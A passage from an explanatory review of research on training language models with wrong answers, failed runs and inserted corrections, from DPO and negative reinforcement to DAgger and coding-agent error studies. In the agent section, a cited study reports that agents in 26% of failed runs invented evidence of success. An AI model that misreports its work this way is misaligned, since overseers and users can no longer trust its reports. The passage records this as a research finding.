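where p₊ comes from the model of right answers and p₋ from the model of wrong ones. If the second copy gives the three answers 10%, 80% and 10%, the ratios are 3, 0.75 and 1, and table salt wins. The first model keeps all its probabilities, so nothing moves.

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty to a single model's loss:

−log(1 − p(wrong answer | question))

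The penalty is zero if the model never gives the wrong answer and grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a right and a wrong answer to the same question. In the notation of Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and the loss is

−log σ( β × [ log π(right)/π_ref(right) − log π(wrong)/π_ref(wrong) ] )

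The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy.

In policy-gradient training, the model generates its own answers and gets a reward of +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into one part for right answers and one for wrong answers. The second part is the total probability of the wrong answers, which training tries to minimize.

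The table shows the three answers after one large update that cuts salt water to 17%, assuming that training can move each answer's score separately. The second half starts with table salt and chlorine swapped.

| | Table salt (right) | Salt water (wrong, in training) | Chlorine (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Penalty alone | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| Preference pair | 74% | 17% | 8% |
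| Before training | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Penalty alone | 13% | 17% | 70% |
| Preference pair | 48% | 17% | 35% |

"Penalty alone" covers both the unlikelihood term and the negative reward, because both lower the wrong answer's score and raise every other answer's score in proportion to its current probability. This helps a lot if the right answer is the model's second choice, but otherwise most of the probability goes to another mistake. A preference pair raises the right answer's score directly, but someone has to supply that answer.

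When a wrong answer has probability p, unlikelihood pushes its score down with strength p, while the negative reward does so with an average strength of p × (1 − p). At 99%, unlikelihood is therefore a hundred times as strong. Zhu and colleagues consider the weaker penalty an advantage, because a wrong solution is full of ordinary words and grammar that the model is right to be confident about. But the weaker penalty also does less to correct a misconception that the model is confident about.

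### A few hundred wrong answers on a science exam

Hamdan and Yuret trained a separate model on wrong answers, which let them vary the number of right and wrong answers independently. They mainly tested Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral on 6,615 questions with the right answers and another on the same questions, each with a randomly chosen wrong option. For each of the 1,172 test questions, they scored every option by the difference between the log probabilities the two copies gave it, and picked the option with the highest score. They also tried two other models and HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

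| Model and test | No fine-tuning | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ARC | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

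Most of the gain came when the number of wrong answers rose from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points on ARC with only eight more updates to the model. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average.

Training on right answers was almost unnecessary. When Hamdan and Yuret replaced the model trained on right answers with the original Mistral, accuracy jumped at about the same point and still ended well above what training on right answers alone achieved.

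Training one copy on right answers made right answers more probable but barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. Training the other on wrong answers made plausible wrong answers much more probable and right answers less so, even though its fine-tuning data contained no right answers. A few hundred wrong answers can't contain much of the science in the test questions, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the original model already contained this knowledge and that training on wrong answers helped bring it out.

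### Science knowledge or the style of wrong options

The second copy could have learned only the style of the wrong options. For example, exam writers may make wrong options shorter or vaguer than the right one. A model trained on wrong options could learn to recognise that style in a few updates, and avoiding it would raise the score without any knowledge of science.

This is a particular worry for HellaSwag, where people wrote the right endings and a language model generated the wrong ones. Its creators filtered out the wrong endings that other models could easily detect, but a model trained on tens of thousands of the remaining ones may still learn to recognise machine-written text. So the jump from 85% to 96% is weak evidence about Mistral's knowledge.

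For ARC, Hamdan and Yuret ran a test that partly answers the objection. They trained the second copy on three kinds of wrong answer:

- a wrong option from the same question ("salt water"),
- a wrong option from a different ARC question ("reduce the energy requirements"),
- text from an unrelated test ("is playing the piano").

The first kind worked best and the third kind worked worst. The first two contain similar text by the same exam writers, so a model could learn the general style of wrong options equally well from either. The extra benefit of the first kind must therefore come from how each wrong answer relates to its question. That relationship could still include superficial habits, such as repeating a word from the question.

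Although the third kind has nothing to do with science exams, it raised accuracy to 70%, compared with 66.3% for right answers alone. That is about a quarter of the full gain. One likely reason is that some phrases are probable after almost any question. A model trained on unrelated answers learns to ignore the question, so dividing by its probabilities removes some of the advantage of these common phrases.

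The test format also makes the original model look weak. The question doesn't include the four options, so Mistral has to give a high probability to the exact wording of the right answer without seeing the alternatives. An obvious comparison would be to show Mistral all four options, as a real exam does, and fine-tune it to pick one. The wrong answers might then help much less.

The method can also only rank answers it is given. Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that two models are awkward to use for generating text, and suggest using them to check answers instead. On a multiple-choice question with four options, rejecting the three wrong ones leaves the right one, but a model writing a ten-line solution can avoid one mistake and make a different one instead.

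### Wrong solutions and wrong steps

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to create new maths problems with solutions. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models to write out solutions, using different amounts of this data, and tested them on primary-school word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

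For rejection sampling, the team generated 100 solutions to each problem with the fine-tuned model and kept up to four that reached the right final answer. Training on these already worked as well as training on twice as many problems with solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini. The model's own solutions worked better partly because they resembled text it was likely to generate anyway, so it had less to memorise.

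However, the check covers only the final answer, so some solutions that pass contain irrelevant or mistaken steps. With enough of these solutions, accuracy stopped improving, and on GSM8K it fell. When the team inserted bad steps into solutions that still ended correctly, rejection sampling produced a worse model than the one it started from.

Setlur and colleagues used DPO to train a model on pairs of right and wrong solutions, which is the usual way to add wrong solutions. The model did no better than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, even after they tuned β.

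One of the GSM8K-style problems suggests why. Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much. How much more does she need? Suppose the model correctly works out that the grandparents gave $30, then leaves it out of the total and answers $35 instead of $5. If training penalises the whole solution, it penalises the correct step along with the mistake.

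Their better method finds the mistake first:

1. Generate eight wrong solutions to each problem.

2. After each step of a wrong solution, have the model finish the solution several times, and estimate its chance of still reaching the right answer.

3. Find the first step where that chance is lowest, and cut the solution off there.

4. Train with DPO on pairs of a correct solution and a wrong one that ends at the bad step.

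Training on wrong solutions helped as much as having eight times as many problems when the training used information about where each solution went wrong. The same solutions did not help when they were used only as whole solutions.

Multiplying the data by eight also reduces errors less than one might expect. The team found that the error rate fell in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of problems. By that rule, eight times as many problems would remove about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% of those on MATH. Rejection sampling, which is equivalent to doubling the number of problems, would remove about 10% and 3%. These estimates don't account for computing time, and the step-by-step method has to generate many extra solutions to find the bad steps.

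### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues tested the effects of learning from right and wrong answers separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, and the model generated eight solutions to each problem in a batch. One version learned only from right solutions, another learned only from wrong ones, and others learned from both through the common reinforcement-learning methods PPO and GRPO.

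They report the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The table gives this share for k = 1 and k = 256.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
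| Both (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

On a single attempt, the model trained only on wrong answers did about as well as the one trained only on right answers, scoring higher on MATH and lower on AIME 2025 and a third test. With 256 attempts, it did clearly better. Training on right answers left the model unable to solve some problems that the original model could solve with enough attempts. The 10-point gap on AIME is only three of its 30 problems, but the pattern was the same on all three tests.

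The difference between the two halves is surprising, because the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer add up to 100%, so lowering one by a point raises the other by a point. With unlimited samples, the two losses would therefore push the model in the same direction. The difference must come from training on a finite sample, with several updates before the model generates fresh answers.

Suppose a problem has two equally good solutions, and the model uses each half the time. By chance, eight attempts might contain five of the first and three of the second. Training only on correct attempts then makes the first solution more common. The next eight attempts start from that mix, so the imbalance can grow until the second solution disappears. Penalising wrong attempts doesn't add this random imbalance, and the penalties stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on the problem. This fits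 another measurement by Zhu and colleagues, in which the variety of the model's output fell sharply after training on right answers alone but stayed close to the original after training on wrong answers alone.

The best results came from training on both right and wrong answers, with right answers given a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. This method scored 76.6% on MATH with one attempt, the same as PPO, and 96.7% with 256 attempts.

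Training on wrong answers alone still requires someone to know the right answers, because a program has to mark each attempt. The original model already solved 63% of the MATH problems on the first try, so the right answer was often among the alternatives that gained probability. The study tested two Qwen models, and Zhu and colleagues recommend their method for models that already know the subject well.

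### How much rejection sampling leaves out

*NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison with rejection sampling. Its method, negative-aware fine-tuning, trains on right answers, as rejection sampling does, but also on wrong ones.

It treats the old model as a mixture of two models, one that gives only its right answers and one that gives only its wrong answers:

**r × π₊ + (1 − r) × π₋ = π_old**

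Here r is the share of the model's answers to a question that are right. In the table-salt example, r is 0.3, π₊ always says table salt, and π₋ says salt water 86% of the time and chlorine 14%. Because the old model and r are known, any change to π₊ also determines π₋, so training a model of wrong answers improves the model of right ones. The loss for a wrong answer is

−log[ (1 − r × R) / (1 − r) ]

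where R is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. At the start, the force against a wrong answer is r / (1 − r). That is 0.43 if the model is right 30% of the time and 9 if it is right 90% of the time, before any extra weight for hard questions. A mistake on a question that the model usually gets right thus counts for much more.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a large enough model, training on wrong answers alone produces the same final model as training on right answers alone. So their experiments, like Zhu's, measure what wrong answers add when data are limited. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests after training on the same roughly 17,000 problems.

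| Model | No training | Rejection sampling | With wrong answers (NFT) | DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.6 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.6 | 52.8 | 59.2 | 59.9 |

Rejection sampling produced 83% of the smaller model's improvement and 78% of the larger one's. The wrong answers added 3.4 and 6.4 points, respectively. They contributed a smaller share here than in the ARC result, where they seemed to produce nearly all of the improvement.

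Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong answers matter more for larger models, which have already memorised enough. Two models are weak evidence for this, especially since only the smaller one had extra maths training.

### When every attempt fails

Negative-aware fine-tuning skips questions that the model always gets wrong. Rejection sampling can't use them either, because there are no right answers to keep. Yet work on an unsolved problem, such as finding a new drug, may produce only failures for a long time.

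A simple penalty for wrong answers teaches a model little when almost every possible answer is wrong. Lee, Amos and Fanti (2025) point out in *BaNEL* that if rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, a batch of failures produces no update. A reward of −1 for failure does produce updates, but their average effect is close to zero because lowering the probability of one wrong answer raises the probability of others. What remains is mostly noise. Lee and colleagues found that long training on failures alone destroyed what the model had learned in pretraining.

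This is consistent with the MATH results from training on wrong answers alone. In those experiments, the probability taken from wrong answers often moved to right ones, and training on a problem stopped once the model no longer got it wrong, but a model that never succeeds gets neither benefit.

Lee and colleagues instead train a separate model on the failures. They generate several times as many new attempts as they need, and calculate for each one

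p(attempt | original model) / p(attempt | model of failures)

A low ratio means the attempt resembles past failures. The method tests only the attempts with the highest ratios, then repeats the process with the new failures. Hamdan and Yuret used the same ratio to rank exam options, but with the original Mistral in place of the model of right answers.

Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and a filter rejects attempts that resemble past failures. If it rejects 90% of attempts but no successes, one in 1,000 of the rest succeeds. If it also rejects half of the successes, the rate is one in 2,000, which is still five times the original rate. The filter fails only if successes look more like past failures than other attempts do. That could easily happen when the past failures include near misses, which may be the attempts most similar to a success.

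On several tasks where success was extremely rare, Lee and colleagues report success rates up to several orders of magnitude higher than those of methods that reward novelty, while testing fewer attempts. Such ratios can be huge because the starting rates are tiny, so the model may still have failed most of the time. But the results show that a model can learn from failures alone, provided they have a pattern it can learn.

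### Plausible wrong solutions

The advantage of near misses on ARC could be specific to multiple-choice questions. In 2026, Di and colleagues tested the same idea on written maths solutions. They trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions by rewarding it when the final answer was wrong but a second model rated the reasoning as good. In one example, the wrong solution got a slightly higher rating than a correct one.

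They then took three models already trained with reinforcement learning and trained them further on pairs of right and wrong solutions. Some pairs used ordinary wrong solutions from rejection sampling, and others used the plausible ones. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests, recalculated from the individual scores because the published averages divide the sum of seven scores by eight.

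| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Plus ordinary wrong solutions | Plus plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

The plausible solutions beat the ordinary ones for all three models, but they improved on reinforcement learning by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, which could be noise. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03%, which the table doesn't support. The gains also varied by test. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the plausible solutions raised the ARC score by 4.8 points but lowered the score on GPQA, a harder science test, by 3.5.

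These models had already learned from their own wrong answers during reinforcement learning, so they may have had little left to gain. The plausible solutions also came from a specially trained model, so they differed from the ordinary ones in more than plausibility. The experiment supports the claim that near misses are better training data than other wrong answers, but not that they help much at this stage.

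### When the right answer also becomes less likely

Preference training can lower the probability of the right answer, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. The loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) depends only on how much the right answer's probability changes relative to the wrong one's, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely.

Suppose that training moves the probabilities in the first example as follows:

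| | Table salt (right) | Salt water (wrong, in the pair) | Chlorine (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| After | 20% | 10% | 70% |

The answer "table salt" was half as likely as "salt water" and is now twice as likely. With β set to 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22, even though the model has become worse at answering the question and now usually outputs "chlorine".

Training on a pair of answers, one right and one wrong, can make the right answer less likely because the same parameters affect many answers. Right and wrong solutions to a maths problem may share most of their lines, and an update that makes the wrong solution less likely can make the shared lines less likely too. The lost probability can then end up on text that appears in neither solution. If training changed each answer's score separately, the pair would always make the right answer more likely.

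A near miss shares more text with the right answer than an absurd mistake does, so it may carry the greatest risk of displacement. Setlur and colleagues found some evidence that similarity can be a problem. When they paired each right solution with the wrong one whose text differed most from it, training worked somewhat better than with ordinary pairs, though not as well as when they found the bad step. They attribute the failure of ordinary pairs to credit going to the wrong steps, but displacement could also have contributed.

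One remedy is to add the ordinary loss on the right answer, so that training also favors keeping that answer probable. Another is to monitor the right answer's probability during training, as well as the gap between it and the wrong answer's probability. A separate model of wrong answers avoids the problem because it does not change the first model.

Penalties can also be too strong. Chen and colleagues had to limit the penalty on wrong answers whose probability was rising, because very heavy penalties reduced accuracy. The penalized answers also need to be actually wrong. When Di and colleagues stopped requiring the "wrong" solutions to have wrong answers, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on five maths tests fell to 27.0%, below the 33.3% it scored before any of this training.

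### Confidence and "I don't know"

All these experiments measured whether a model gets more answers right. None tested calibration or whether the models declined to answer when they should have.

Zhu and colleagues found that training on right answers alone left 8.8% of the MATH problems unsolved after 256 attempts, compared with 3.1% for training on wrong answers alone. A model that never finds the right answer in 256 attempts may be too sure of its mistakes. But a model with more varied answers isn't necessarily better calibrated, since it can spread its probability over many wrong answers without identifying them as wrong.

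These experiments also score "I don't know" as a wrong answer, as do most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Researchers could easily repeat the experiments with a reward for "I don't know" between those for right and wrong answers.

### Gains by type and number of wrong answers

The table compares training that includes wrong answers with positive-only training, except where it names another comparison.

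| Study | Type of wrong answer | Dose | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamdan and Yuret, Mistral-7B on ARC | Wrong option from the same question | 6,615 | 14.9 points |
| Same | Text from an unrelated test | Up to 6,615 | About 4 points |
| Setlur and colleagues | Whole wrong solutions, paired with right ones | Varies with the number of problems | None over ordinary fine-tuning |
| Same | Wrong solutions cut off at the bad step | 8 per problem | Equal to 8 times the problems, against 2 times for rejection sampling |
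| Zhu and colleagues, MATH | The model's own wrong solutions, without right ones | Those among 8 attempts per problem in each batch | 1.6 points with 1 attempt, 5.7 with 256 |
| Chen and colleagues, 7B and 32B | The model's own wrong solutions, with right ones | Those from about 17,000 problems | 3.4 and 6.4 points over rejection sampling |
| Di and colleagues | Ordinary wrong solutions, paired with right ones | Not comparable | Loss of 0.6 to 4.4 points against reinforcement learning |
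| Same | Plausible wrong solutions, paired with right ones | Not comparable | 0.3 to 0.6 points over reinforcement learning |
| Lee and colleagues | Failures only, on tasks with almost no successes | Varies by task | Up to several orders of magnitude over methods that reward novelty |

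## Can a model recover from mistakes it has never seen?

When a model drives a car or repairs a program, each action changes the situation in which it has to choose the next one, whereas a wrong answer on an exam doesn't change the next question. If a model learns to drive from recordings of an expert who never leaves the lane, its first steering error puts it somewhere that none of the recordings show.

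This is a severe case of selection on inputs. Situations that follow a mistake have almost no chance of entering the training data, so a model that makes one has to extrapolate to recover.

### How errors compound

Training a model to copy an expert's actions is called imitation learning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell about how badly it can go. Let T be the number of steps in a task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let e be the share of steps on which the model's choice differs from the expert's, measured in the situations the expert gets into. Then

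**extra cost of plain imitation ≤ e × T²**

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the limit is 100, the highest possible cost over 100 steps. So the theorem doesn't rule out a model that agrees with the expert 99% of the time and still fails at every step.

A model can have an average error of 1% when tested on an expert's steps and still fail at every step when it acts on its own. This is possible because the error is averaged over all the steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the model always gets the first one wrong but would get the other 99 right if it were in the expert's position. Its average error is 1%, but if the wrong first step takes it somewhere it can't get back from, it fails at all 100 steps.

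Errors are usually more spread out than that. If each step in a 100-step run has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, 63% of runs contain at least one. If the first mistake also makes every later step wrong, the average run has about 37 wrong steps.

A second mistake can sometimes undo the first. Suppose a model should alternate between "left" and "right", and it chooses each word based on its own previous word. A slip puts it out of step, and all its answers are wrong until another slip puts it back. If it slips on average once per 100 answers, a formula that Ross and colleagues cite for predicting sequences gives about 29 wrong answers in 100, compared with one if each slip affected only its own step.

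The same 1% error rate can therefore produce anywhere from one wrong step to 100, depending on what happens after a mistake. Doubling the task's length to 200 steps doubles the number of isolated mistakes but quadruples the worst-case limit.

### Corrections for the model's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.

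2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.

3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.

4. Add the answers to the existing data, train a new model on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

The expert can also share control in the early rounds. Otherwise a poor first model may spend much of its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

With DAgger, the limit on the extra cost becomes

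**u × e × T, plus a constant**

where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always limit the damage to a cost of 3, the main term is 3 × 0.01 × 100 = 3. But if a robot drops a glass, no expert can undo it. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the limit is no better than before.

The guarantee also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to u × T, and this version of the theorem assumes unlimited runs in each round. The error rate e now covers the situations that the learners themselves get into. These may be harder than the expert's, so a model with 1% error on demonstrations may not achieve 1% here.

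DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

DAgger records the right action for each situation that the model's mistakes lead to, including situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. It never labels the mistakes themselves as wrong. More demonstrations of perfect driving could still help by lowering e. At an error rate of 0.1%, the 37 wrong steps in the example above would fall to about five, but the model still wouldn't have learned how to get back into its lane.

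### Pretraining on mistakes and corrections

A language model writing out a solution faces a similar problem, because each sentence it writes becomes part of the text it continues. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that writers delete their mistakes before they publish. Ordinary text therefore rarely shows an error followed immediately by its correction.

They put such corrections into pretraining data and measured the effect. A program generated primary-school maths problems about quantities that depend on each other, such as the number of backpacks in a school, which depends on the number of rooms and the backpacks in each room. The arithmetic is trivial, but the model has to calculate the quantities in a workable order. Its most common mistake is to start on a quantity too early, such as the total number of backpacks before it has calculated how many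 are in each room.

The team imitated this mistake. Before each step of a correct solution, the program inserted a false start with a fixed probability, followed by a marker meaning "go back". It could then insert another with the same probability, so a rate of 50% produced an average of one false start per step.

Ye and colleagues tried rates from 1% to 50%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so a higher rate of mistakes meant fewer training problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with two of the hardest tests shown separately. The training problems in the medium set needed at most 15 operations, and those in the hard set at most 21.

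| False-start rate in training | Average of all tests | Medium set, 23 operations | Hard set, 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 77.7 | 84.0 |
| 5% | 93.3 | 83.9 | 86.9 |
| 10% | 94.9 | 90.6 | 87.2 |
| 20% | 96.2 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| 40% | 96.4 | 90.6 | 94.8 |
| 50% | 97.5 | 93.6 | 93.9 |

The gains came from problems longer than any in the training data. Every model solved at least 99% of problems whose lengths appeared in the training data. If each operation has the same risk of an uncorrected mistake, and one such mistake makes the answer wrong, then solving 77.7% of the 23-operation problems implies an error rate of about 1.1% per operation, and solving 93.6% implies about 0.3%.

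Training a model on many mistakes doesn't necessarily lead it to make many. At a rate of 20%, a correct start is still four times as likely as a false one, and the model made fewer than 0.3 false starts per problem. Even at 50%, the false starts are spread over many possibilities. If there are two correct ways to continue and eight wrong ones, each correct one has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks likely text will usually pick a correct one. Models trained at the 50% rate still made two to four false starts per problem.

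Engineers can keep a model from learning to imitate mistakes by masking them. The model still reads the masked text, but training doesn't make that text more probable. Masking made little difference here. At the 50% rate, the average was 97.7% with masking and 97.5% without it.

The training data in this experiment were ideal because every false start was of one known type and every correction was right. The models learned only these puzzles, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much a general-purpose model would gain.

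### Noticing a mistake without correcting it

Models pretrained only on correct solutions could often recognise mistakes. Ye and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activity of one such model, and it predicted with 99% accuracy whether the quantity the model had just named could be calculated yet.

They then had the model go back to the end of the previous sentence and try again whenever such a classifier detected a mistake, up to ten times per problem. This only raised accuracy on the medium set's 23-operation problems from 78% to about 80%. Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting errors is a different skill from detecting them.

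That may be only part of the explanation. The 99% figure covers all quantities, most of which are easy to judge. On the model's actual mistakes, the classifier was right only about 60% of the time, and a perfect detector gave much better results. Trying again also helps only if the model chooses differently. Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper in the series, found that many of these mistakes are systematic. The model's internal activity already marks the wrong quantity as ready before it writes anything, so a second attempt may well repeat the error.

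### Adding the mistakes later

Most engineers start from a model that somebody else has pretrained, so they can add corrections only in fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues tested this with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. When they fine-tuned on data with a 20% false-start rate, average accuracy ranged from 85.2% to 92.9%, depending on the settings. The model scored 91.8% without this fine-tuning, and pretraining on the same kind of data gave 96.2%.

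Masking mattered more in fine-tuning. Accuracy with the smallest LoRA setting was 85.2% without masking and 90.5% with it. With a small update, a model apparently learns to make false starts more easily than it learns to recover from them. Ye and colleagues suspect that recovery requires the model to change its internal calculations, which a few additional parameters can't do.

Fine-tuning all the parameters did work, reaching 96.9%, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining and did no better than pretraining on false starts for the same total number of tokens. Ye and colleagues advise putting corrections into pretraining, but their results don't show that fine-tuning comes too late to teach correction, only that LoRA changes too little of the model and full fine-tuning needs a lot of data.

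The researchers also tried a simpler method that requires no understanding of the problem: inserting a later step from the same solution as a false start. Some of these steps could already be calculated at that point, so they weren't all mistakes. When false starts were inserted at a 10% rate, average accuracy was still 95.5%, slightly better than with genuine mistakes at that rate. At 50%, it fell to 74.6%. False starts drawn from anywhere in the problem, including quantities the solution never needs, helped less, with accuracy peaking at 93.5%. A step that belongs in the solution but comes too early is closer to being correct, which may be why the model learned more from it.

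### How current agents respond to errors

Language-model agents act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. When they succeed, they have usually made errors and recovered from them. *Failure as a Process* (2026) summarises a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Failed runs contained visible error signals about as often as successful ones (72% and 74%), but agents acted on the signals 37% of the time in failed runs and 92% of the time in successful ones.

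This doesn't prove that ignoring signals caused the failures, since harder tasks may produce messages that are harder to act on. Agents in failed runs often tried to fix something, but repairs aimed at the wrong cause took up 39% of the steps they wasted after the run had gone wrong. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent invented evidence of success, usually once the run could no longer be recovered.

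Some errors give no signal. *DUDA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents diagnose urban problems from data, found that crashes can guide an agent towards a repair, while an invalid analysis that runs without crashing may go unnoticed. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tests agents that use a computer across several applications, the median error horizon is 17 steps. An agent that checks only its latest action would miss most of these errors.

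Existing training data seldom include long delays between a mistake and its visible effect. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* describes AgentNet, a collection of 22,600 human demonstrations that keeps people's mistakes and adds a comment to each step. But the people knew what they were trying to do, so their mistakes were mostly mis-clicks, typos and opening the wrong menu, which showed within a step. In a collection of artificial errors, the average run lasts only 3.8 steps, too short to contain a 17-step delay.

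A record of a failure can also make a small model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. After a tool call failed, a model's probability of repeating it rose from 6% to 54%, measured over a fixed set of alternatives. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them, and the failed call is part of that text. Replacing the exact call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. The models behind current coding agents are far larger, so the 54% may not hold for them.

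### Discarding, labelling or correcting a failed run

Developers commonly train agents on successful runs and discard the rest, much as rejection sampling does with maths solutions. This wastes information if the same failures recur. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which describes a framework for educational agents, reports a 500-task run in which 142 tasks failed. Of those failures, 115 resembled at least one later failure. The similarity measure compares written descriptions of the errors, so it may partly reflect how similar the tasks were.

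Discarding failed runs also doesn't remove every mistake. *GeoDisaster* (2026), on agents that analyse disasters from maps and images, notes that a run can succeed despite errors if later actions make up for them. A model trained to copy the whole run learns those errors too. The project instead replaced each wrong action with one that a program could check against the rules of the task.

A second option is to keep the failed run and label it. Renxi Wang and colleagues proposed this for agents in *Learning from Failure* (2024), adding text to the training runs that marks each one as a success or a failure. When people use the agent, they give it the success label. But a label on the whole run doesn't identify the bad step. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* describes this limitation in ProCUA-SFT, a collection of 93,566 computer-generated desktop runs in which failed runs are labeled only with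 a final verdict. In the toxicity experiments described earlier, labels on training text worked well on one test and barely at all on another.

Adding a correction is the most informative treatment, but it takes the most work because someone has to find the error, propose a better action and check that it works. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), a stronger model reads the failed run and writes new training examples that teach the general procedure. The stronger model is told not to reveal the answer to the original task, since the agent could memorise it.

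Successful runs that contain errors also contain the steps that corrected them. *SWE-Mirror* (2025) compared three ways of training coding agents on such runs. Masking the errors worked better than deleting every turn that contained one, for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the advantage grew with the amount of data. With masking, the agent still reads the error and its consequences, so it can learn the step that fixed them, whereas deletion removes the error and leaves only the fix.

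### Fifty thousand agent failures

The largest attempt to add corrections is the Agent Error Dataset, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues introduced in a 2026 paper of the same name. According to Sina's Chinese news report *AI智能体会犯错，但没人认真记录过这5万次失败* (2026), it contains over 50,000 failures by agents built on 23 language models, in 33 environments. These failures arose naturally, whereas *Aegis* (2025) created over 9,500 failures by injecting faults into successful runs. Injecting faults makes the location of each error certain but may miss the kinds of error agents make by themselves.

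To diagnose a failure, the team's system identifies the step where the agent went wrong, quotes evidence from the run and suggests a better action. Of 11,116 attempted diagnoses, 57.4% passed a check on the evidence. The team then tested suggestions by running the agent twice from just before the error, once with the suggested action and once with the original.

The new action succeeded in 51.1% of 3,062 such pairs, and the original in 18.4%. The comparison matters because an agent may succeed on another attempt by luck. In 470 of the 1,564 pairs where the new action worked, the supposedly wrong action also worked, and without the comparison the team would have counted these as repairs. In about 36% of all pairs, only the new action succeeded.

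Training on diagnoses taught a small model to find errors in runs like those it had trained on. After fine-tuning on 1,656 tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with the reference labels about which step was wrong 63.6% of the time, up from 47.2%. Claude Opus 5 scored 54.7% and GPT-6 Astra 50.7%. But the Qwen model had trained on labels from the same source, so it could have learned how that source tends to assign errors to steps. On one independent test it improved from 25.5% to about 33–35%, and on another it got worse in two of three training runs. When the team removed tasks that overlapped with the training data, the remaining improvement could have been due to chance.

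A further experiment asked whether the corrections make an agent better at its tasks. The team compared four kinds of training data:

- successful runs only,
- prevention, which shows the right action at the point of the error and leaves the error out,
- correction, which keeps the error, its result and the action that fixes it,
- correction with an added sentence about what the agent had misunderstood.

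In a simplified shopping environment, training that included corrective actions beat training on successes alone by 6.67 percentage points. In a text adventure, every version that used repairs did worse than training on successes alone, by up to almost 10 points. Many of the new failures came from running out of steps, so the agents may have spent too long fixing mistakes. In two other environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, training on prevention left the agent 5.22 and 9.33 points below the untrained model, and the team couldn't establish why.

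So the evidence that training on corrections helps is much stronger for synthetic maths than for agents. The comparisons also differ in how well they control for the amount of data.

| Comparison | Result | Control for amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues: pretraining with corrections or without mistakes | 97.5% against 91.8% | Same number of tokens, so fewer problems with corrections |
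| Ye and colleagues: full fine-tuning on corrections or pretraining on them | About equal | Same total number of tokens |
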